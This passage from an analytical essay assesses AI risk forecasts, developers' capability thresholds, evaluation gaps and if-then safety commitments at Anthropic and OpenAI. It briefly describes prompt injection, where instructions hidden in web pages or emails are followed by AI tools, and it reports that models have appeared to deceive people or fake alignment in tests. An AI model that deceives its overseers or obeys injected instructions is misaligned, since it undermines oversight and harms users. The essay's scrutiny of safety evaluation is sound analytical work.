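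Britain changed course mainly because of evidence. A new government also took office in July 2024, but the NCSC kept publishing assessments and the institute that Sunak founded kept testing models. Both bodies could therefore revise the official view without a minister having to admit a mistake.

In the United States, the 2024 finding on open-weight models depended on a president's order and lost its official backing when he left office. The 2026 shift happened under a single administration, so an election cannot explain it. Events probably explain it, but without the government's reasons, nobody can say how much of it was a response to test results and how much to alarm about Mythos Preview.

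Official claims have also become harder to compare over time because governments have used "super intelligence" to mean different things. In 2023, Sunak used it for the kind of AI that humanity might lose control of. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes outside audits. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*, an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for all AI.

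## What did commentators say, and did the warnings age any better?

Commentators usually can't test unreleased models, so their reassurances depend on arguments about how AI works or how societies change. Some of these arguments failed within three years, and a few of the people who made them said so. Warnings have a mixed record too.

### Mars, decades and a wall

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, is "reputed to have said" in 2015 that worrying about human extinction from AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). The comparison suggests that the worry can wait, because Mars can't be overcrowded until people have settled it, which would take a long time and be hard to miss. But the comparison doesn't include a date or indicate what event in AI would correspond to the first settlement, so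 nobody can say whether Ng has been wrong.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, would take "years, maybe decades". That has held so far, but it is consistent with AGI arriving in either 2027 or 2060. In a 2023 paper, LeCun and Jacob Browning argued more specifically that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Newer models also learn from images and from practising tasks with checkable answers, so the argument is little reassurance about them, though their success doesn't refute it.

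In July 2025 Brookings, a think tank in Washington, wrote that AI firms were "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity. It argued that exponential growth cannot go on forever and that companies were already getting less from making models bigger. The newer method, letting models compute for longer before answering, had brought smaller gains, it said, mostly in science, mathematics, logic and coding. Brookings also cited a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to make superintelligence safe.

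This argument's weakness is its list of exceptions. Hacking and AI research both consist largely of coding, so a model that improved only in those four areas could still become dangerous. By August 2026, Claude was leading more than 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, according to company figures cited in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The sentence about technicians was therefore out of date after about 13 months. The broader claim is harder to judge because Brookings did not define "very close".

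### Changing one's mind in public

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who once doubted that AI would advance so quickly, sets a good standard for openly changing one's mind. In *On being wrong about AI* (Aaronson), he writes that he did not invent "convoluted reasons" why his earlier scepticism was right all along.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, mostly meets that standard. In early 2023, he published *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* in his newsletter, Noahpinion, about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Smith listed ways humanity could die out, including nuclear war, bioweapons and killer robots, and found "no plausible mechanism" by which an LLM could cause any of them. He argued that LLMs only talk, and only when someone prompts them. He said they could not get into a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do".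 They might teach a terrorist to make a weapon, he wrote, but the terrorist could also learn this from a determined search of the published literature.

Companies later built and trained LLMs to operate other software. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, February 2026), Smith called it "a big miss" that he had not realised that code is a language too, and that a model able to write it can do much more than talk. He still thought he had been right about the LLMs of early 2023. That is reasonable, but he had also made a forecast about the technology. His title was about what LLMs were "going to" do, and he had doubted that they brought AGI any closer.

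Smith's greatest fear is now a terrorist who gets an AI model to design viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them. He says he is not an expert in biology and doesn't know whether this is possible. In the Cambridge trial, beginners with AI did no better on the main measure than beginners with only the internet. That result fits his 2023 comparison with search engines better than his new fear, but the trial tested hands-on skill, which a fully automated laboratory would not need.

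Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, changed his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is an even better fit for these abilities, because a company can measure whether a change makes training more efficient without a new theory of why it works.

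The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the prize problem without being able to do either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but he no longer treats it as a reason to expect a long wait.

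### The same comfort for a new reason

In 2023, Smith argued that LLMs could not kill everyone, though he accepted that AGI might. In late 2025, before he revised his view, he gave a new reason to stay calm, arguing that even a superintelligence would probably choose to live in peace with people. He repeated this argument in his February post, pointing out that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. Buhl and colleagues expected AI developers to make the same shift, from arguing that their systems are unable to cause harm to arguing that they would behave well. A model's failure on a hacking test would not support Smith's newer argument.

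By November 2026, the argument had moved again, to whether AI would soon improve itself so quickly that it caused an "intelligence explosion". Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this is the right debate, but summarises both sides. The technology writer Ramez Naam had argued on 27 September that no explosion was imminent. He argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and that each improvement would speed up research by less than the last. He also argued that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating.

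METR contradicted the last of these points 39 days later, on 5 November. It reported that progress at Anthropic had accelerated in late 2025 and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The report relied on unpublished data, so Naam could not have known this. His points about diminishing returns have held up better. Smith cites an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each step costs more than the one before.

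### A claim about people and organisations

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reassurance. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products from it, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each of these steps limits how quickly AI can spread. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to remain in control of AI without drastic government intervention.

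The quality of a new model neither confirms nor refutes this view. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who had moved towards their view as a result might have misunderstood it. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call for serious reform of institutions and much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

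Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better for the economy than for misuse, because a hospital may need years to reorganise itself around AI, while a hacker needs only a model and a target. They do not claim otherwise, which is partly why they emphasise resilience, and they do not use "normal" to mean "harmless".

They have also said what would prove them wrong. In November 2025, they published a joint statement with forecasters who expect far faster change, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two groups define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. If someone develops and deploys it within a decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

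That is a real ending condition, but it would come too late to help anyone prepare. Two others might come sooner:

- **Recursive self-improvement**, in which AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if this happens. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, predicts it within two to ten years and argues that it would make their limits on AI's abilities irrelevant.
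- **Success at open-ended research**, where no computer can check the answer. In the first tests that Kapoor and colleagues report, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that the best AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests regularly as an early warning. If reviewers began to accept the papers, that would count against them.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan told a conference in the summer of 2026 that his framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke with the past. He took that possibility seriously but was still not "particularly losing sleep over it", much as Sunak had advised in 2023.

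In the joint statement, both groups also expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, AI arguably did this in 2026, though people still chose the problems.

### Warnings that failed or came early

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages, and released the full model that November, after students had built their own copies. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

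The warning about GPT-2 is easier to judge than Amodei's warning about biology, because anyone could download the full model and it had no safeguards that might explain the lack of harm. The warning was mistaken about GPT-2 itself but early about language models in general, since GPT-4 could draft convincing phishing emails four years later. OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, and it treated the staged release partly as practice for stronger models.

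Before the 2024 elections, many commentators warned that AI-generated fakes would disrupt them. Some fakes did circulate, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary. But there is no good evidence that AI-generated material decided a major election that year. Predictions of widespread disruption therefore failed, though more modest predictions that fakes would circulate came true. Many warnings cannot be scored because the commentators did not say how much disruption they expected. Fears of AI propaganda lasted beyond 2024, but a member of the team behind *AI 2027*, quoted on the AI blog Second Thoughts, acknowledged that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

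### Right direction, wrong speed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known dated warning, described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman. 2027 was only the most likely single year, though many readers took the title as the forecast. The medians, the years by which each forecaster thought strong AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, were later. According to Asterisk, three of the team had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out in April 2025. By November they had revised them to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

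The team later estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, according to Second Thoughts. The scenario takes about 33 months to reach the end of 2027, so at that speed it would take about 51 months (33 ÷ 0.65) and end in the middle of 2029. But the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the team found only 17 percent of the effect it had predicted. METR's November report on Anthropic suggests that this figure may have risen since.

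The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, usefully separates where a forecaster thinks AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. *AI 2027* has been broadly right about the direction, but the pace it predicted has so far been too fast. Brookings was wrong about the direction of AI research, although it may yet be right that superintelligence is far off.

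### Warnings that nobody can score yet

*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) counts at least one wave of alarm about AI a year since March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. The letter asked whether to risk minds that "might eventually" outnumber and replace people. It set no deadline, so the passing of time can't refute it. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". This warning has a date but no probability, so if AI hasn't killed us all by then, Coxon can still say that it could have.

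Critics sometimes count warnings that nobody gave as failed predictions. Smith acknowledged in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent person predicting human extinction from AI, did not expect the chatbots of the time to cause it. Humanity's survival since then is therefore not evidence against Yudkowsky's argument about much more capable AI.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warned in an interview published on 16 November 2026 that, if nobody slows development, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If none exists by November 2027, that would favour a critic who put the chance at one in a hundred by only about 1.5 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.67), because Christiano also thought this the likelier result. If one does exist, that would favour Christiano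 by 33 to one.

Two researchers gave different forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would become more competent than any human expert before 2029, following an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the *AI 2027* team, put the chance above 50 percent. Both forecasts can be scored, although one outcome will not settle which of them judges AI better.

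### Why a list of bad predictions proves little

| Claim or warning | Date or period given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2015: like overpopulation on Mars | None | Too vague to score |
| LeCun, 2024: AGI is not close | "Years, maybe decades" | Held so far |
| Smith, 2023: LLMs only talk | None | Overtaken without warning |
| Brookings, 2025: agents are not close to a technician's level in AI research | None | Overtaken without warning |
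| Patel, early 2026: superintelligence is far off | Most of a decade or more | Replaced, openly |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: AI's effects will take decades | Decades | Held so far |
| OpenAI, 2019: people might misuse GPT-2 | None | Early; little harm from GPT-2 itself |
| Various, before 2024: AI fakes will disrupt elections | 2024 | Failed, where specific |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: superhuman AI | 2027 most likely | Not yet due; running slow |
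| Christiano, 2026: AI that could overthrow the government | One in three within a year | Not yet due |

Anyone could make either side look foolish by adding more of its failed predictions to this table. People remember and repeat the most embarrassing predictions and forget the dull ones that came true. Suppose sceptics make 1,000 predictions and get 50 wrong, while people who warn of danger make 1,000 and get 300 wrong. Someone who picked the ten worst from each group would have two equally embarrassing lists, even though the second group was wrong six times as often.

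Choosing which people to check creates the same problem. Luu examines one prominent critic of the AI industry in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. In 2022, Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found them generally wrong too, in their reasoning as well as their results. Neither review shows how often sceptics or enthusiasts are wrong as a group, because both started with people already famous for their predictions.

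Essays about changing one's mind are also a poor sample, because someone who doubted the warnings in 2015 and still doubts them has less reason to write one. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who first reported in 2015 on people worried about AI, now credits them in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews), where he discloses that he works for a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

People can only compile a list of extinction warnings if they are still alive, so every warning on it will be false or not yet due, however good the reasoning behind it was. A fairer count would include every prediction made by a group of people over a set period, both chosen in advance, and report how many were too vague to score.

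## Why can "not yet" be renewed without end?

Commentators often protect a prediction from being proved wrong by leaving out the date. AI developers publish test results with their claims, which should make the claims easier to refute, but a developer can still write "not yet" about one model after another without ever having to retract it. Five features of how developers make and test these claims allow this even when the developers are honest, and many reassurances have more than one of them.

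### Five ways a claim survives

If a threshold is vague, no result clearly crosses it. In early 2026, critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards its framework required against misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own over long periods. But OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability, so it is hard to see what test result could have triggered the safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear.

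Even a clear test stops being useful once models reach the top of its scale. Building a harder one takes time, so a developer that wants to keep claiming its models are not yet dangerous usually has to use weaker evidence. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, relying mainly on a staff survey once its automated tests had become too easy for the model. A reader who sees only the conclusion won't notice that the evidence has changed.

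Developers often build their next model before anyone can collect strong evidence about the current one. METR finished reviewing Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 and automated research 20 days after the company announced a much more capable model. This delay weakens reassuring findings more than warnings, because newer models are usually more capable. If an old model is dangerous, its successors probably are too, but evidence that the old model is harmless reveals little about them. A developer can still dismiss a late warning by pointing out that it concerns an old model.

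Developers also rarely specify whether they mean "no evidence of danger" or "evidence of no danger", which call for different tests. To test whether a model helps people, researchers normally start by assuming that it doesn't, and drop that assumption only if the difference between people with and without the model is too large to be explained by chance. A small trial usually can't rule out chance, so the easiest way to find no evidence of danger is to test very few people. To find evidence of no danger, researchers have to choose the largest gain they could tolerate and then show that the true gain is very probably smaller. Medical researchers use a similar method to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one.

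The second kind of test needs many more people. In OpenAI's 2024 biology trial, the standard error was about 0.28 standard deviations. Even if both groups had scored exactly the same, OpenAI could have excluded only gains of more than about half a standard deviation (1.645 × 0.28 ≈ 0.46, at the usual 95 percent confidence). Suppose it had wanted to exclude any gain above 0.2 standard deviations. To have a four in five chance of managing this with a model that gave no help at all, it would have needed this many people in each group:

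2 × ((1.645 + 0.84) ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 309

That is about 12 times the 25 it had.

The developer sets the threshold, runs the test and makes money from the model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI defined the High level, chose the three main tests, decided that the results fell short and released the product. This doesn't show that OpenAI judged wrongly, and developers sometimes decide against their own interests, as Anthropic did when it added costly protections to Claude Opus 4. But outsiders can seldom tell how much the conflict of interest affected a decision. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of published evaluation reports, found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

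### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, contains an unusually frank account of being unable to say either "not yet" or "now" (Anthropic, 2026).

When Anthropic wrote the original policy in 2023, it hoped that capability thresholds would trigger its own safeguards and also help persuade other companies and governments to act. If a model became able to support every stage of making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would protect that model and then present the evidence to them. This plan depended on the evidence being clear once a model reached the threshold.

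Anthropic found its thresholds for biology "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models knew enough to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. The company called this position a "zone of ambiguity". It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, whose results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

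Because of the uncertainty, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof, but the same evidence did not persuade anyone else to require them. Anthropic wrote that its doubts made for "a weak external case" that the whole industry should act, at a time when governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic blamed the immature science of testing, but its own vague threshold is also part of the explanation. The Cambridge trial's best estimate was that AI made beginners about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. If the threshold had been a doubling, a larger trial could have settled the matter. But Anthropic wrote only "significantly help", and until someone attaches a number to "significantly", no trial of any size can settle whether 1.4 times is enough.

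### What would change a developer's mind?

Eight months before Anthropic's announcement, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) made a related complaint about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what developers do about safety, argued that the companies published test scores, often high ones, and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion or what results would have changed it.

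Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did "not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" in making such weapons. It shared results from only six multiple-choice tests and gave no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether DeepMind believed the model was weaker than a human expert or would have considered it safe even if it were stronger. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, but it did not explain why the model was still below High. OpenAI's deep research tool solved 70 percent of professional-level hacking exercises, and OpenAI did not say what score would have worried it.

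Publishing a cut-off score would not be enough unless the developer also committed to a method for running the test. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 using a method that gave the model several attempts. If DeepMind had promised to act at 0.5, the model would have been below the cut-off under the first method and above it under the second.

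None of the commenters on the post is identifiable as a developer. One defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that existing tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model could pass them and still be of limited practical use. That is a good reason to distrust an alarming score, but a developer that believes it could still name the harder test it would accept.

Stein-Perlman thought it "should be easy" for companies to explain what would change their minds, though he doubted that test results had much effect on their decisions. That doubt now looks too pessimistic, since OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. Developers have been slower to improve their explanations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting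 chemical and biological tests, and still called that October for developers to be more open. In November, OpenAI named three hacking tests on which excellent results were necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, so readers knew which results would rule out that rating but not which would lead to it.

### "Just off on timing"

People with no financial interest in a claim also find ways to defend it after it fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics over about two decades for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many of those whose forecasts failed defended their reasoning by saying that the event had almost happened, that an unforeseeable shock had prevented it, or that the forecast's conditions had not been met. Some said they were "just off on timing", meaning that the event had not happened yet but would.

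Being off on timing is a legitimate excuse up to a point, and Tetlock worked out where the point is. He asked experts in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident in her theory. She thinks it gives a 70 percent chance of a war within five years, while the rival theory gives 20 percent. If five years pass without a war, her confidence in her theory should fall to

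(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.6

She can reasonably still believe the theory, but with 60 percent confidence instead of 80. Tetlock found that experts who lost such bets typically adjusted their confidence by much less than the arithmetic required.

The excuse of being wrong only about timing is more useful to people who warn about AI than to people who reassure, because a danger that hasn't arrived can always still arrive. The *AI 2027* team published its revised dates and estimated how far events were lagging behind the scenario. Tetlock would want this from someone who was off on timing, even though the later dates may look like the same excuse. People who said a danger was far away can't use the excuse once the danger arrives. They are more likely to say that it doesn't count, perhaps because the model attacked only a simulated network. Sometimes they are right, as with the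 British forecast about fully automated attacks, so the fair test is whether they drew the distinction beforehand.

Tetlock's findings apply less well to developers. His experts were defending old forecasts, while a company that writes "not yet" about a new model is usually making a new claim based on new tests. His remedy may be more useful to both sides. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposed that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets in advance, and that scorecards reward them for honouring the result. The joint statement by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams was a step in this direction, because both teams agreed on an outcome that would count against one of them.

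### Safe flights and safe releases

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. She expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The records showed that they had consistently followed their procedures.

On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the shuttle's boosters. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why this did not alarm the engineers more. At first, erosion on one flight was followed by less or none on the next, so they thought they had fixed the problem. Later it became so frequent that it seemed normal, and each safe return strengthened this belief. Senior reviewers relied on the project teams for information, so they approved the teams' judgement instead of testing it. Before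 the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". A departure from the standard does no harm, so people repeat it until it becomes the standard. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. Even if every flight had a 12 percent chance of ending in one, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about one time in 20 (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05).

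*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in the same way. At NASA, engineers originally had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues believe that the burden of proof in AI has shifted similarly, and that developers treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe. Past success is even weaker evidence in AI than it was at NASA, because the shuttle kept flying with much the same seals, while each new AI model is a different and usually more capable system.

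The comparison with NASA works less well for the biology ratings. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic accepted the burden of proof, which is the reverse of what happened at NASA. Testing a new model against an unchanged threshold and finding that it falls below is not deviance either. Vaughan's idea applies when a company says a result would matter and then carries on as before after getting it.

A closer parallel may be prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and an AI tool follows them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, discusses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to this flaw. Like O-ring erosion, the flaw is known and keeps recurring. As of December 2025, prompt injection had not yet caused the kind of economic harm that makes headlines, and Willison worried that nobody would care until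 it did.

Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no proof of such a drift, since its full record exists only after the disaster. Companies that revise their safety policies might be lowering their standards or learning from experience. To tell which, the paper suggests checking whether the revisions follow new safety evidence or moves by competitors. But a researcher could count Anthropic's February revision as either learning or drift, because the company cited the ambiguity of its tests, which is evidence about safety, but also an unfavourable political climate and safeguards that it could not achieve alone.

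### What would people have agreed to in 2020?

One proposal for resisting such drift is the "retroactive if-then commitment", which applies the kind of promise Karnofsky recommended to the past. People would ask what they would have agreed in 2020 should stop AI development, then act as though they had agreed to it. Their list might have included an AI system that seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' values. Models have since done such things, at least in tests, so under the proposal developers should pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the developers have put them in place. Developers would have to stop whenever a model looked potentially dangerous, even if it was unclear whether it had reached a milestone, as in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity.

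But nobody agreed to a list of milestones in 2020. A commitment has force because people accept it before they know the outcome. Someone writing the 2020 list today knows what models can do, so they can choose milestones that models have already passed or, if they are a sceptic, ones that models haven't. We can't check which list people would have accepted in 2020.

People also learn which milestones matter. In 2019, someone could sensibly have promised to halt development once AI could write plausible fake news. GPT-2 came close enough to worry OpenAI, but little harm followed from it. Holding someone to that promise now would mean ignoring what people have learned since.

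Documents that people wrote at the time are a better guide than the imaginary list. In 2024, Karnofsky described a tripwire for biological weapons that included a budget, a deadline and a rough probability of success, and anyone can compare it with later evidence. The imaginary list is still useful as a private check. Someone who isn't alarmed by what models do now, but would have been in 2020, should be able to name what they have learned since.

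### When renewal is honest

A developer that keeps saying "not yet" may be doing its job. If any new model could be the first dangerous one, the responsible course is to test each one and report the result, and for a while the result will be the same. A doctor who screens a patient every year and finds nothing is not being evasive. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, so some repetition is expected. If the reports stopped, readers would have to rely on older evidence.

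A renewed claim is informative only if the developer would have said something else had the model been dangerous. Suppose the developer would say "not yet" about 95 percent of safe models and 10 percent of dangerous ones. A "not yet" is then 9.5 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous (0.95 ÷ 0.10). If the developer would say the same about 90 percent of dangerous models, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and the announcement is almost no evidence that the model is safe, even if it is true.

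Nobody knows the real percentages, but a developer's past answers give some idea of them. Anthropic's biology tests cleared Claude Sonnet 4 but not Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI raised its hacking rating from High to Critical. These processes could produce unwelcome answers, so their reassuring answers are more credible. On automated research, Anthropic has never announced that a model reached the threshold, and it has changed the threshold and lost its most concrete tests. Its "not yet" may well be correct, but readers have less reason to believe that a different model would have got a different answer.

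They also need to know whether the grounds for the claim have weakened since last time. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its grounds had weakened for automated research, but it had not always been so open. In early 2025, it wrote of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the LAB-Bench biology tests were saturated and could no longer be used to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, when Anthropic released the Claude 4 models three months later, it did not mention this warning and reported only that the models were below the threshold.

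## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds?

A developer that names a capability threshold and says what it will do there has also said when its reassurance that AI is not yet dangerous will stop applying. In 2025, Anthropic reached one of its thresholds or could no longer show that it hadn't. OpenAI reached its highest threshold in 2026. Both companies added protections and carried on. Between these two events, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its protections were not ready.

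### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky and METR developed the idea together in 2023. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR expected these voluntary policies to reduce the risk but not to be enough on their own. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper works through the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

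The developer starts by naming the ability and explaining why it is dangerous. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. Karnofsky hypothesizes that an expert could guide a novice remotely by exchanging messages, pictures and video. If a model could do the same, any terrorist with access to it would have an expert adviser. The danger also depends on things other than AI. For example, strict controls on synthetic DNA might stop a novice no matter how good the advice was.

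Next, the developer needs a test. A realistic laboratory trial is slow and expensive, so Karnofsky suggests using a human expert to help design a cheaper test. Researchers would let only some participants in a laboratory exercise message the expert, and see where the expert helps most. They could then turn the conversations into quick automated tests, such as showing a model a photo of someone's half-finished work and asking what went wrong.

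Once models pass the tests that are easy to run, the developer needs a harder one. In his paper on tripwires, Karnofsky calls this a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. If a model passes, there is no practical way left to show that it is below the threshold, so the developer should act as though it may well be above it.

The developer also leaves a margin, acting when tests suggest that the model is close to the threshold, because protections take time to build. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a developer tests its models each time effective compute quadruples, a model that is a factor of six below the threshold at one test will still be a factor of 1.5 below it at the next (6 ÷ 4). But in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that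 it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin. It dropped the number from its policy because nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence.

The developer then lists its protections against misuse and theft. A team of testers tries to get around the misuse safeguards and approves them only if it can't. For theft, RAND has published guidelines on the security needed to stop different kinds of attacker.

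Finally, the developer says what happens if the protections are not ready. Under Karnofsky's rule, it may then neither release nor keep the model. In practice, this means pausing development as a model approaches the threshold, since there is no point in training a model the developer cannot keep.

Karnofsky also accepted that companies might want an "escape clause" letting them abandon the commitment if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. In 2024, he hoped this situation was not imminent.

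### Anthropic applies its protections early

Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, it applied them. This was how Karnofsky had meant the margin to work. Anthropic did not have to pause, because it had the protections ready.

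The policy seems to be a large part of why they were ready. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on it, and describes the preparations in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Researchers prioritized the AI filters that block dangerous answers, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Other departments then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, keep running costs low, and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the policy, only some teams would have treated this work as urgent, and the safeguards would have been weak.

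He helped design the policy, so he has a reason to credit it. But he says he is unsure whether the filters were worth all the effort, which makes his account more believable.

The record on security is more mixed. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes it harder to copy a file as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky worries that this took attention from more ordinary security work. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required, with some thinking it meant stopping even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights.

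On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic relaxed the security standard. The old version required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new version exempted all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but Anthropic met a standard it had just made easier to meet. Karnofsky thinks that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, so under a strict reading of the old wording, Anthropic might have had to pause as it had promised.

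### What OpenAI said it would do at Critical

OpenAI had two and a half years to prepare for a Critical model, and it changed its plan during that time. The table compares its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws a Critical model can exploit without human help | Flaws of every severity "across all software projects" | Flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems |
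| Continuing development | Only if protections bring the remaining risk down to High or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
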